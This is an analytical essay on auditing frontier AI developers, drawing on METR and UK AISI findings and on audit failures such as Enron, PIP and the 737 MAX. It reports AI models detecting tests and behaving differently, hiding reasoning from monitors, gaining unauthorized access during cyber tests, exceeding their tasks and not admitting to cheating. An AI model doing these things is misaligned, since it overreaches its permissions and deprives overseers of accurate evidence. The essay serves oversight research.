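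Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since details of how a leading company trains its models would be valuable to rivals. But they leave readers to take a good deal on trust. For instance, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz suspects that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. That may be so, but METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were uncertain how to put it together.

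### What outsiders added

One way to judge these assessments is by what the public would not have learned from the developers. By that measure, the acceleration estimate alone has fairly low value. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 in September, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and another of about 1.7 for a Haiku model. METR drew on additional internal models and raised the estimate to 1.9.

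The gap between Anthropic's public and private statements is a better example. Employees could have noticed it, but an outsider who had both versions was able to publish the comparison. The companies also had not published the weaknesses METR found in their monitoring, the incidents they had told METR about in confidence, or any joint judgment of what agents could get away with at all four companies.

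An outside inquiry can help a developer find problems even before the outsider has read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while compiling transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic published the fourth incident itself, but it might well not have found it without METR's inquiry.

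Outside testing can also cause incidents. All four of those incidents happened during tests built by the same evaluation partner, with an internet connection left open by mistake. UK AISI had its own case in August, when Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 test runs in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI reported this first, and Anthropic's analysis followed in October. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI says it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, and began to monitor tests in real time before it resumed most of the paused tests.

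### When a model suspects a test

A test is a poor guide to how a model will behave in real use if the model can tell it is being tested and acts differently as a result. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. OpenAI also says that its newer models can often recognize a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

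A suspicious model does not necessarily behave differently. The damage depends on two gaps, and a little algebra shows how they combine. Let *s* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, and *r* the share of real tasks in which it does. Let *b* be its rate of bad behavior when it suspects nothing, and *c* the rate when it is suspicious. The test then shows a rate of *sc* + (1 − *s*)*b*, while the real rate is *rc* + (1 − *r*)*b*. The test therefore understates the real rate by

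(*s* − *r*)(*b* − *c*).

The test is sound if the model behaves the same either way, in which case *b* equals *c*, or if it is just as suspicious at work as in the laboratory.

Suppose that *s* is 96%, as in AISI's test. The other numbers in this example are invented. The model suspects a test in 10% of real tasks, misbehaves in 2% of runs when it suspects nothing, and never misbehaves when it is suspicious. It would then misbehave in 0.08% of test runs and 1.8% of real tasks, which is more than 20 times as often. An auditor who ran 1,000 tests would have a 45% chance of seeing no bad behavior, even though the model would misbehave about 18 times in every 1,000 real tasks. More tests of the same kind would give her a more precise estimate of the 0.08% rate, but not of the rate in real tasks.

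When a model suspects that it is being tested, good behavior is weaker evidence than it would be from a model that could not tell. Cheating is still informative, because the suspicion does not explain it away. Tests of ability are less affected, unless the model deliberately underperforms. Checks of release records and interviews with staff do not depend on what the model suspects.

In its Frontier Risk Report, METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment or to tests designed to measure a model's tendencies. It relied more on incidents from actual work and on cheating in difficult tasks. This was sensible because models increasingly recognize tests, but it means an assessor can only use incidents that somebody noticed.

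#### Can an auditor detect the suspicion?

The main way to tell whether a model suspects it is being tested is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Several recent models have speculated there about whether they were in a test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, expects more capable models to get better at concealing such suspicions, so the problem would become harder to detect as it got worse. A new model that mentions testing less often could be less suspicious, or it could be better at hiding its suspicion.

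Asking a model afterward whether it cheated on a test is not a reliable check. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited in its cybersecurity tests, they did not consistently admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases, The Decoder reports. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, says developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the software that tests those same models. A misaligned model in that position could interfere with its own testing.

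Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. In May METR judged that reading it was likely to work for monitoring, partly because the most advanced models needed to reason in words to do hard tasks. By December AISI had found that, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models it had tested was about six minutes, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, say that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster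 than they had anticipated.

AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. METR's reassurance about written reasoning may therefore have been valid for only months, and an auditor would have to check it again for each new model.

More realistic tests would help, since a model can detect a test from details such as an odd reply from a tool or implausible names in a customer database. An auditor could also compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in a sample of logs from ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test. A large difference would be a warning even if the model had passed every test. The auditor would need access to the developer's logs, which she would have at AAL-2 but not at AAL-1.

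## What makes a paid auditor report honestly?

Companies in most industries choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors at about half of a group of factories, and compared the results with those from the rest.

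### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996, Gujarat required plants in its dirtier industries to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired its own auditor, who had to visit three times, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000 rupees ($800). Some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

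The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. At about half of them, the researchers assigned the auditor at random. A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the more accurate half of the auditors getting 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter getting 35,000.

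The colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. For soot and other particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors still misreported, since readings just under the limit remained much more common in audits than in the repeat checks.

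Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the same firms reporting more honestly when lying was no longer profitable, rather than from the new rules attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if extreme readings from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator rarely punished small violations severely, so accurate audits mainly gave the worst polluters a reason to cut pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where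 a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show which of them made auditors report more honestly. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. Higher pay without checks would give a dishonest auditor more money, and with checks but no random assignment, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency so that plants would hire them again. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomized that change. The regulator approved a version of the reforms in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines required random assignment.

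### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, though they believe every third-party audit market has the same underlying conflict of interest. The finding that carries over best is that certificates, penalties that existed on paper and a three-year limit did little to keep auditors honest while the plant still chose and paid them. An AI auditor's professional code deserves similar skepticism if the developer can replace her with someone more lenient.

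The repeat checks are harder to copy in AI auditing. Two competent people who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar readings, but two teams that test a model for dangerous abilities may disagree because one was better at drawing them out, or because the developer changed the model in between. Gujarat's auditors also mostly knew, or could easily have found out, that their numbers were false, whereas an honest auditor of an AI model might still miss a problem, which no payment scheme would fix.

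An auditor with few clients is also less likely to have a false report checked. Suppose an auditor falsifies one report for each of *k* clients, and each report has an independent 20% chance of a repeat check. The chance that at least one false report gets checked is 1 − 0.8ᵏ, which is 67% for five clients and 89% for ten, but only 20% for an auditor whose one client is a frontier developer. Because there are so few frontier developers, it would make more sense to repeat part of every audit than one audit in five.

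The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant. Where AI audits are voluntary, a truthful report may have no consequence beyond embarrassment.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company, used partnerships outside its accounts to hide debts and losses, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts for years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work.

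That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the account mattered a great deal to the Houston partners who ran it. In February 2001 senior Andersen staff discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist who advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron's managers complained about him, and Andersen took him off the account.

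Andersen's auditors also had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and Enron hired some of their colleagues, including one who became Enron's chief accounting officer. The only regular outside check on Andersen's audit work came from other accounting firms, which reviewed each other under a scheme the profession ran. Deloitte published a favorable review of Andersen about a month after Enron's bankruptcy.

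Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The act also banned auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for their audit clients, and made independent directors, not managers, responsible for choosing the auditor. But the audited company still pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator asked Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, and that Congress declined.

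Inspection alone has not made auditing reliable. The board's inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for some part of the opinion. The inspectors pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Several hundred thousand women received PIP implants. European law required a private certifier to approve the company's quality system, and let the company choose and pay that certifier. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German firm.

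TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand. The certifier never tested an implant or examined PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

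TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless they had evidence of a fault. A certifier that demanded more than the law required would have raised its clients' costs and risked losing them to a competitor. The European Union has since required surprise visits at least once every five years, but manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

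The PIP case is probably a closer parallel for early AI audits than the Andersen case, because TÜV Rheinland saw mainly what its client had prepared, whereas Andersen's staff had seen enough to worry. Independent funding would not have helped much if TÜV Rheinland's visits had stayed predictable and it had still reviewed only paperwork.

### Who chooses, pays and checks AI auditors?

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR placed six people inside Anthropic in October 2026 with access comparable to an employee's, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. A month earlier, Anthropic also made an agreement with the consulting company Accenture. The table compares these arrangements with the older cases.

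| Auditor and client | Who chose the auditor | Who paid | Who checked the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges |
| Andersen at Enron | Enron | Enron | Other accounting firms |
| TÜV Rheinland at PIP | PIP | PIP | Public authorities, which licensed it |
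| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | No regular outside check |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No regular outside check |

METR is funded by donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has never taken money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. The companies do give it large amounts of free computing credit, known as tokens, for its tests and research. This funding arrangement solves the payment problem better than most audit markets do, but METR still depends on developers for access, and a developer that disliked its findings could choose not to invite it back.

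Independence also costs money, because METR competes for staff with the companies it assesses. Its founder, Barnes, says it needs people who might otherwise work at frontier labs, and that hiring is the main constraint on how much it can publish. METR offers base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, according to its *Careers* page. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, so skilled people may now be scarcer than money. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. By that standard, six people are very few for a company of Anthropic's size.

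An auditor who holds several developers' secrets is also a target for attackers, and a leak of trade secrets would give every developer a good excuse to refuse access. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a credential for publicly available models and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice partly because a developer had supplied the credits free, so there was no bill and no spending limit. In May, other attackers probed its systems while a fault left some unpublished data in a database exposed, including sensitive model outputs that should not have been stored there. An independent researcher found and reported the fault. METR believes that no sensitive information was accessed in either case, but it treated both as near misses, hired a head of security and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

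#### The growing market

Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic admits there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and would prefer pooled or government funding to paying Accenture directly.

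The payment is only part of the conflict of interest. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. A damning report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. This looks uncomfortably like the mix of auditing and consulting that Congress restricted after Enron. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company, but an evaluator can have a stake in Anthropic's success without owning shares.

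Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and talking to Hugging Face, and defense contractors such as Booz Allen evaluate AI for their clients. With more evaluators, it would be easier to replace one that has a conflict of interest, but developers could also more easily choose a lenient one.

Not all nonprofit-minded evaluators share METR's position on payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as in larger and more established industries. There is a good case for this, since donors can change their minds and the public shouldn't have to rely on charity to inspect some of the world's richest companies. But paying auditors in established industries did not prevent the failures involving Andersen and TÜV Rheinland.

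### Are evaluators too close to the labs?

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to leading AI companies. Critics also object to ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has directed a lot of money to reducing AI risks. Curi's examples include a lead outside investigator of the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach, whose husband later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee who moved to METR.

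METR replied that the husband joined the board only after the investigation had ended, and that it takes no funding from frontier labs. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and people from the labs are well suited to evaluate models. Both replies are reasonable, but neither removes the conflict.

The two charges imply different biases. Friends and future employers at a lab would tend to make an evaluator lenient, whereas donors who fear a catastrophe from AI might prefer alarming findings. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) connects the two by arguing that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators. METR, for example, lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support. The fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large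 funding round. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspected those companies.

METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, such as the difference between the public and private versions of its August risk report. This is some evidence that METR is not lenient, but outsiders can't know how many criticisms it considered and dropped.

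Personal ties may matter more than donors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Working inside a developer could strengthen such ties. Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk and a badge, go to Friday drinks, and then find it hard to criticize people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in the same article. Andersen had an office at Enron, which lends some support to that warning, but auditors who stay outside see much less.

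METR aims to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. The test in its conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. In its study of Anthropic's research speed, METR disclosed that one evaluator had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment in AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman also points out that a former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. For comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

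Banning everyone who had worked at a lab within four years would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems. The rule that American heart associations use for medical guidelines would suit AI better. It lets an expert with a relevant commercial tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. A recent OpenAI employee could explain how the company's systems work while someone else decides the audit's conclusions. Job talks between an evaluator and a lab during an audit are easier to handle, because the evaluator can postpone them or leave the audit team.

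### Comparing the remedies

Pooled fees would stop a developer from paying its auditor directly. Each developer might pay a compulsory levy based on its computing power, and a separate body would spend the money. Anthropic favors something like this. But a pool would not be enough if developers still picked their auditors. Duflo and colleagues expect that companies would then keep shopping for favorable ones. If the pool were voluntary, a developer could also threaten to leave it.

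Having a public body assign auditors would address that, and it is the change most worth copying from Gujarat. The body could remove auditors with serious conflicts, then draw at random from those qualified for the job. A pure lottery would work badly because only a handful of teams are capable, and some of them have ties to a particular developer. A public register such as California's could supply the list of auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as one certainly would at an AI developer. The main danger is that a government that didn't want problems reported could fill the list with auditors unlikely to report them.

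Rotation looks weaker. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors from inventing readings, because an auditor who must leave one client still wants to please the next. A new auditor may notice what the last one missed, but has to learn the systems from scratch. For AI, it makes more sense to keep the same auditing organization and rotate the individuals it places inside a developer every year or two. That would limit friendships with the developer's staff while keeping some knowledge of its systems.

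Auditor liability would give injured people someone to sue and make careless work expensive. But it is slow. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent only in 2021, eleven years after the PIP fraud came to light. Liability can also do too much damage. Andersen collapsed after a 2002 conviction for obstructing justice over destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then large companies had four major audit firms to choose from instead of five. Heavy damages could bankrupt a small nonprofit evaluator and leave the market to companies like Accenture. It would be safer to hold auditors liable for fraud or gross negligence, but not for an honest failure to find a hidden ability.

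Repeat audits are the quickest to start. A second team could recheck a random part of the first team's work at every developer, using a saved copy of the same model and the same logs. It could also use planted faults, an idea similar to a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that Duflo and colleagues mention. For example, a few people at the developer could secretly add some unreviewed agent runs to the log, and the second team would check whether the first team reported them. If nobody warned the first team, this would test its skill as well as its honesty. These checks would need the developer's cooperation but no new law, and existing donors could probably afford them.

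## How can quality be controlled in an AI service that keeps changing?

An audit of an AI developer can go out of date within weeks because the developer keeps changing its products. Aviation has a slower version of the same problem. Manufacturers modify a design for decades, build thousands of aircraft from it, and sell them to airlines that maintain them in different ways. Regulators therefore check the design, the factory, each aircraft and the airline separately.

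### Four checks before takeoff

In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for most of these checks.

| Check | What someone has to show | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Design (type certificate) | Analysis, ground tests and flight tests show that the design meets safety standards | Changes to the design need approval too |
| Factory (production certificate) | The manufacturer's quality system will turn out aircraft that match the approved design | The FAA keeps inspecting the factory |
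| Each aircraft (airworthiness certificate) | This aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly | The certificate stays valid only with proper maintenance |
| Airline | The airline trains its crews and maintains and operates its aircraft safely | Regulators keep watch, and many airlines also have an industry safety audit about every two years |

Commercial aviation has a very good safety record on the whole. Raji and colleagues, who borrowed from aerospace for their internal AI audits, cited a worldwide rate of one commercial airline accident per two million flights.

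Copies of a piece of software are identical, so the inspection of each aircraft has no close equivalent in AI, but the factory approval does. An outside body could approve the process a developer uses to produce each new version, from training and testing to the decision to release it, and keep inspecting that process.

US aviation also has a rule for deciding which design changes need close attention. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on safety. Any other change is major and needs fuller approval. The rule is sensible, but it relies heavily on what the manufacturer tells the regulator about the change.

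### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, the software did this repeatedly because of false readings from a single sensor. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

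Boeing had done much of the certification work itself. Under the Organization Designation Authorization program, the FAA can delegate parts of certification to a manufacturer, whose employees then act on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to the trade publication World of Aviation.

In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA still significantly misunderstood MCAS. The agency's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing aircraft model, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*,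 dates the missed flaws to certification work in 2015 and 2016, at least two years before that crash.

During this period Boeing also raised the limit on how far the MCAS software could move the horizontal tail at one time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA engineers did not know about the change. Boeing had a reason to downplay the software. Describing MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more pilot training, according to a 2013 internal note that a House of Representatives committee later obtained.

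The FAA then had to recheck the aircraft before it could fly again. Even after two crashes and under intense public scrutiny, this review was less independent than it appeared. The Senate Commerce Committee, whose staff spent twenty months following up whistleblower disclosures, reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

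The FAA agreed to all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but the inspector general was still unsure that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems in the part of Boeing that did this delegated work.

### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an almost new Alaska Airlines 737-9 with 177 people on board. The panel, a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. CBS News reports that eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could make a repair, and someone had closed it again without the four bolts that hold it in place. Investigators said that any one of the bolts could have prevented the blowout, according to Michigan Public (2025). After seventeen months they still did not know who had closed the plug.

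NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* explains that nobody did a quality inspection of the door plug because nobody had recorded the work on it. Boeing's procedures also reserved this job for particular technicians, none of whom was at work when the plug was closed.

The NTSB mainly blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight for the Alaska Flight 1282 accident, but it found that the FAA's "ineffective compliance enforcement surveillance and audit planning activities" had contributed. Broderick's *Alaska Flight 1282 Probe Spotlights Boeing And FAA Shortcomings* reports that both Boeing and the FAA had known about the chronic problems behind the accident. More access would not have helped the FAA much, because it already had the warning signs and failed to act on them effectively. FLYING's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska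 Door Plug Failure* lists remedies including a redesigned plug, structured training, better tracking of removed parts, and stronger FAA surveillance of manufacturing.

AI developers could easily repeat both mistakes. A developer can describe a significant change as minor, and if inspections depend on a record of each change, an unrecorded change will escape inspection.

### What a quality-management system requires

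A quality-management system is the set of rules, roles and records that an organization uses to keep its work to a standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies this idea to AI. It requires an organization to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people. It also requires the organization to plan changes, keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds.

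The standard lets each organization set most of its own objectives and decide how much risk to accept, so two developers with very different attitudes to risk could both be certified. A certificate shows that a company has an orderly way of managing AI, which is worth knowing, but not that any particular model is safe.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets rules for the bodies that issue these certificates, as it does for certifiers of all kinds of management systems. Under this standard, a certificate lasts three years, and the certifier has to visit at least once a year and can't sell advice on the management systems it certifies. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for AI, including what auditors have to know about the technology. Clients must tell their certifier about major changes to the management system, but a new model that goes through the same procedures as the last one may not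 count as such a change.

The EU AI Act ties quality management to a particular product, for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 17 lists thirteen things the quality-management system has to include, among them a procedure for managing modifications, tests before, during and after development, and a plan for monitoring the AI system in use. Before the AI system goes on sale, the company also has to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements.

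For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the company does this assessment itself. An outside certifier, called a notified body, takes part for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. For those biometric systems, the notified body must also audit the quality system periodically. This is a fairly weak outside check for uses the law calls high-risk. The PIP breast implant case also shows how little certifiers can learn from reviewing prepared paperwork.

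The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the first date to December 2, 2027, and the second to August 2, 2028. A general-purpose model is not in itself a high-risk system, so frontier developers mostly fall under other parts of the Act and its Code of Practice.

### Eight releases between audits

Suppose an auditor visits a developer once a year and the developer releases a new version every six weeks. If she finishes auditing a version just as it goes out, eight more will follow before her next audit. The version she examined will be the latest for only six weeks, or about 12% of the year.

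Suppose, for illustration, that each new release has a 5% chance of breaking something she relied on. The chance that at least one of the eight releases does so is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If the fault is equally likely to arrive with any of the eight, on average it will arrive in week 27 and go unaudited for another 25 weeks. That 25-week average depends on the release schedule, not on the 5% figure.

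A full audit of every release would be impractical. Even an audit at AAL-1, the lightest level, can take months, so the developer would often release the next version before the auditor had finished. Eight such audits a year would cost between $2.4 million and $4.8 million.

A service also changes more often than its developer releases new models, because the developer can at any time alter its filters, its tools or the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. For a customer, any of these changes can matter more than a new model.

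Some problems also arise before there is a release to check. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught incidents such as the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A model that a developer uses internally for months could do harm before any customer sees it.

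### Which checks can keep up?

#### Re-audit triggers

A trigger is a change or event that calls for a full or partial audit before the next yearly visit. Obvious candidates are a new underlying model, a weaker safeguard, wider permissions for an agent, and a serious incident. Triggers focus the auditor's time where the risk has probably changed most.

The EU AI Act requires a company to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which means a change that the company did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the company described in advance do not count, even if the system keeps learning in use. This works well when a developer can predict what will change and by how much, but less well for a new frontier model, which may have abilities that nobody predicted.

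A developer could also accidentally avoid a new audit by making a series of small changes. Suppose a rule requires a new audit whenever a release has a failure rate more than 5% higher than the previous release. Eight releases that each raise the rate by 4% would never trigger an audit, but the last would fail about 37% more often than the audited version (1.04⁸ ≈ 1.37). The rule should therefore compare each release with the last audited version.

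The larger weakness is that the developer usually decides whether a change meets the trigger. Boeing's 2013 note illustrates the temptation to understate a change. An auditor needs to examine some of the changes the developer called minor, or she will see only those it was willing to call major.

#### Change logs

A change log records what changed, when, why, who approved it and which tests the new version passed. Makers of medical devices in the US already have to keep a similar record, called a "design history file". According to Raji and colleagues, it documents a device's design, reviews, tests and changes, and includes a risk assessment that the manufacturer must keep up to date.

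For AI, the log should also include the tests themselves. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats test sets, pass marks and grading methods as part of the evidence for compliance, because companies use test results to decide whether to release a version, withdraw it or give it more autonomy. A developer that does not keep this evidence can later explain its decision in whatever way suits it. If a developer lowered a pass mark from 99% to 97% the day before a release, that should be one of the first things an auditor asks about.

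A log of changes takes little work to keep and makes every other check easier, but it doesn't prevent problems by itself. Like Boeing's paperwork, it can also be missing entries. An auditor can find some of the gaps by comparing the log with records that computers make automatically, such as the history of what software ran on the live servers. If the software changed on a day with no entry in the log, she has found an unrecorded change.

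#### Continuous monitoring

Monitoring checks the service between releases and shows what happens in real use. Software can now do much of the transcript reading this requires. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts for incidents, a first scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those, which few outside auditors could have paid people to do.

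But a monitor can detect only the problems it was set up to detect, in the places it checks, which is why Anthropic's earlier search missed an incident. Monitoring also tends to find problems after they have affected somebody. If the developer runs the monitor, outsiders need a way to check that it works and that the developer reports the problems it finds.

#### Sampling releases

An auditor could also pick a few releases at random, without warning, and check them closely. Suppose she checks two of the eight and never misses a fault in a release she checks. If the fault exists in only one release, she has a 25% chance of catching it. If it stays in every later release, checking any of those would also catch it, and her chance rises to 75% on average across the eight releases where it could first appear.

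Sampling is therefore much better at finding lasting faults and bad habits than at finding single lapses. A developer that skipped its tests on half of its releases would have a 79% chance of being caught. Surprise matters because a developer that knew which two releases the auditor would pick could be careful with only those.

#### Using them together

The most sensible arrangement combines these checks. The developer would log every change, and large changes would trigger a new audit of the affected parts. An outside body would check a random sample of the changes the developer had called minor. Monitoring would be continuous, and the yearly auditor would spend much of each visit checking whether the log, the audit triggers and the monitoring had worked.

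People who work inside the developer could do this more easily than occasional visitors. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier developers committed in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo warns that the commitment may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Influence is probably the hardest of these to secure, because an evaluator who finds a fault in a model may only be able to report it, whereas a quality inspector in a factory can hold back a faulty part.

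### When the parts change separately

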